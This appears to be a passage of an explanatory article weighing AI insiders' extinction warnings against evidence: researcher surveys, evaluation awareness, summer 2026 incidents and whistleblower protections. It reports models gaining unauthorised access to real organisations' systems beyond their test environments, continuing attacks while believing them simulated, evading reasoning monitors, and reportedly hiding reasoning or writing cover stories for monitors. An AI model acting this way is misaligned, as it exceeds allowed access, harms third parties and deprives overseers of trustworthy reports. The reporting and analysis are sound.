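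Surveys of AI researchers in general go back further. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median was 10% when the question mentioned people losing control of AI. AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The medians were again 5% and 10%. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

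Hubinger's 10% is more pessimistic than the researchers' typical answer, although the figures look similar. He meant that everyone would die within ten years, whereas the researchers' 5% and 10% had no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction, such as humanity permanently losing its power. About two-thirds of the respondents also thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Only around 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and they answered three years before the events that alarmed Coxon, so some will have changed their minds since, in either direction.

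### What AI models already do

Coxon told Mills that AI models "know when they're being tested". Researchers had published evidence of this more than a year earlier. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

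The companies report the same thing in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs of such awareness and reported that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

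"Know" is still too strong a word, because models also mistake real situations for tests. In several incidents that came to light in summer 2026, Anthropic's models did this with real computer systems.

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. During a test of hacking ability, its models had got out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Independent confirmation comes from Hugging Face, which had detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

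Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident that the search had missed. A much wider scan, of roughly 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the public depends largely on the company's own account of them. However, Anthropic had little reason to invent the incidents, because it was about to sell shares.

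Other organisations had similar experiences. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions online during the institute's testing, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* mentions an episode at Meta.

Insiders and journalists sometimes described these cases as if they were the same. Marks wrote that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" although nobody had asked them to, and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, also wrote that both companies' models had broken out. That fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, but Anthropic's models used an internet connection left open by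 mistake. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access and had instructed them to attack a fictional target.

In July, Anthropic took these facts to mean that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was encouraged that its newest model had stopped the attack once it identified the target as real. In a longer investigation published on 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, Anthropic withdrew much of this reassurance.

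The investigators restarted the models from various points in the records, sometimes after changing the evidence. The newest model kept attacking in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless. It also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

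That correction brought Anthropic closer to the insiders' view, but much of the same investigation supports sceptics. The models kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions or to coordinate with other models. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of one scenario, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. However, the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real one.

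Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an independent inquiry into the incidents. METR has also checked another part of Coxon's warning, that the companies are racing towards AI that improves itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

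METR is willing to agree with the companies it reviews. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it agreed with the company's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the evidence, as Anthropic acknowledged. METR's November estimate is the best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Readers can't fully check it, though, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Research that moves twice as fast also falls far short of the runaway process Coxon fears, in which each model quickly builds a better one.

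Outsiders know least about the models that companies haven't released. Mills's sources said that the most advanced of these sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Anthropic's investigation offers some indirect support for this claim. One of the company's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. That doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

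### What may happen next

Predictions of extinction are much harder to check. There are no earlier cases to count, and even waiting wouldn't help much. Suppose Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Survival until then would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (99% to 90%), which would barely distinguish between them.

The published numbers don't all measure the same thing either. Hinton's 10 to 20% refers to extinction, but Dario Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean many things. Paul Christiano's warning is conditional. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without much better alignment. Axios observed that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but people outside hear it as they would an aircraft's failure rate.

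Dividing a forecast into steps helps show what evidence bears on each. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only if the step above it has happened.

| Step, within ten years | Worried insider | Sceptic | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | 70% | 50% | METR's estimate and other measures of progress |
| People lose control of it | 40% | 5% | The incidents of summer 2026 and tests of alignment |
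| The loss of control kills everyone | 40% | 10% | Arguments only |
| All three | 11% | 0.25% | |

The insider's final figure is about 45 times the sceptic's, but very little of that gap comes from their disagreement over how capable AI will become. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on that first step, 8 on the second and 4 on the third. The evidence is strongest on the first step, where they nearly agree. The summer's incidents are relevant to the second step, but the models involved were far less capable than those the forecast covers.

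Insiders have also been wrong about timing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Three years later, METR measured a doubling of pace.

A sceptic can accept every confirmed fact about the incidents and still reject the warning. The companies had switched off the usual safeguards and told the models to hack something. Anthropic's test environments were also not sealed as intended, and the company believes that sealing them would have prevented its incidents. The models followed their instructions too single-mindedly, but showed no sign of having goals of their own. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits,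 as saying that these have "generally been security incidents". People have decades of practice in dealing with those. On this reading, the insiders have extrapolated from some badly run experiments to the end of humanity.

This account of what happened at Anthropic is convincing, but it fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI's models got past barriers meant to contain them. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and said that alignment looked much harder than his own work. The sceptical reading also depends on security improving at least as fast as the models, and Anthropic wrote that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. The evidence outsiders have been able to check gives good reason to think the companies can't yet reliably control their models, but much less reason to put the chance of extinction at 10% rather than 1%.

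### How insiders can get their evidence checked

Unlike readers on X, a public authority can sometimes demand Anthropic's records. Three measures are meant to protect insiders who go to such an authority, and two are in force.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers or internal investigators |
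| EU AI Act, Article 87 | In force since 2 August 2026 | People who learn of a breach of the Act through their work, including former staff and contractors | National authorities, the EU's AI Office or the company |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in May 2025 and not law | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal regulators, Congress or the company |

SB 53 covers warnings about breaches of the law itself and about a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must give staff an anonymous way to report internally. Sharma, who led safeguards research, would probably have qualified for protection. Coxon might not have, because his job was to make models more capable. A post on X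 also isn't a report to the attorney general.

The EU's rules cover more people but fewer subjects. Article 87 of the AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, so an employee must suspect a breach, and a general fear of superintelligence wouldn't count. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Office has had a confidential online reporting channel since November 2025. Anyone can use it, but EU law would give little protection to an employee in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed her.

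The American bill would come closest to what the *Right to Warn* letter called for. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law, and employers could not make staff sign that protection away. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

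States may act first. The lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of insiders' reports under SB 53, which should give the public a first idea of how many insiders have used the law.
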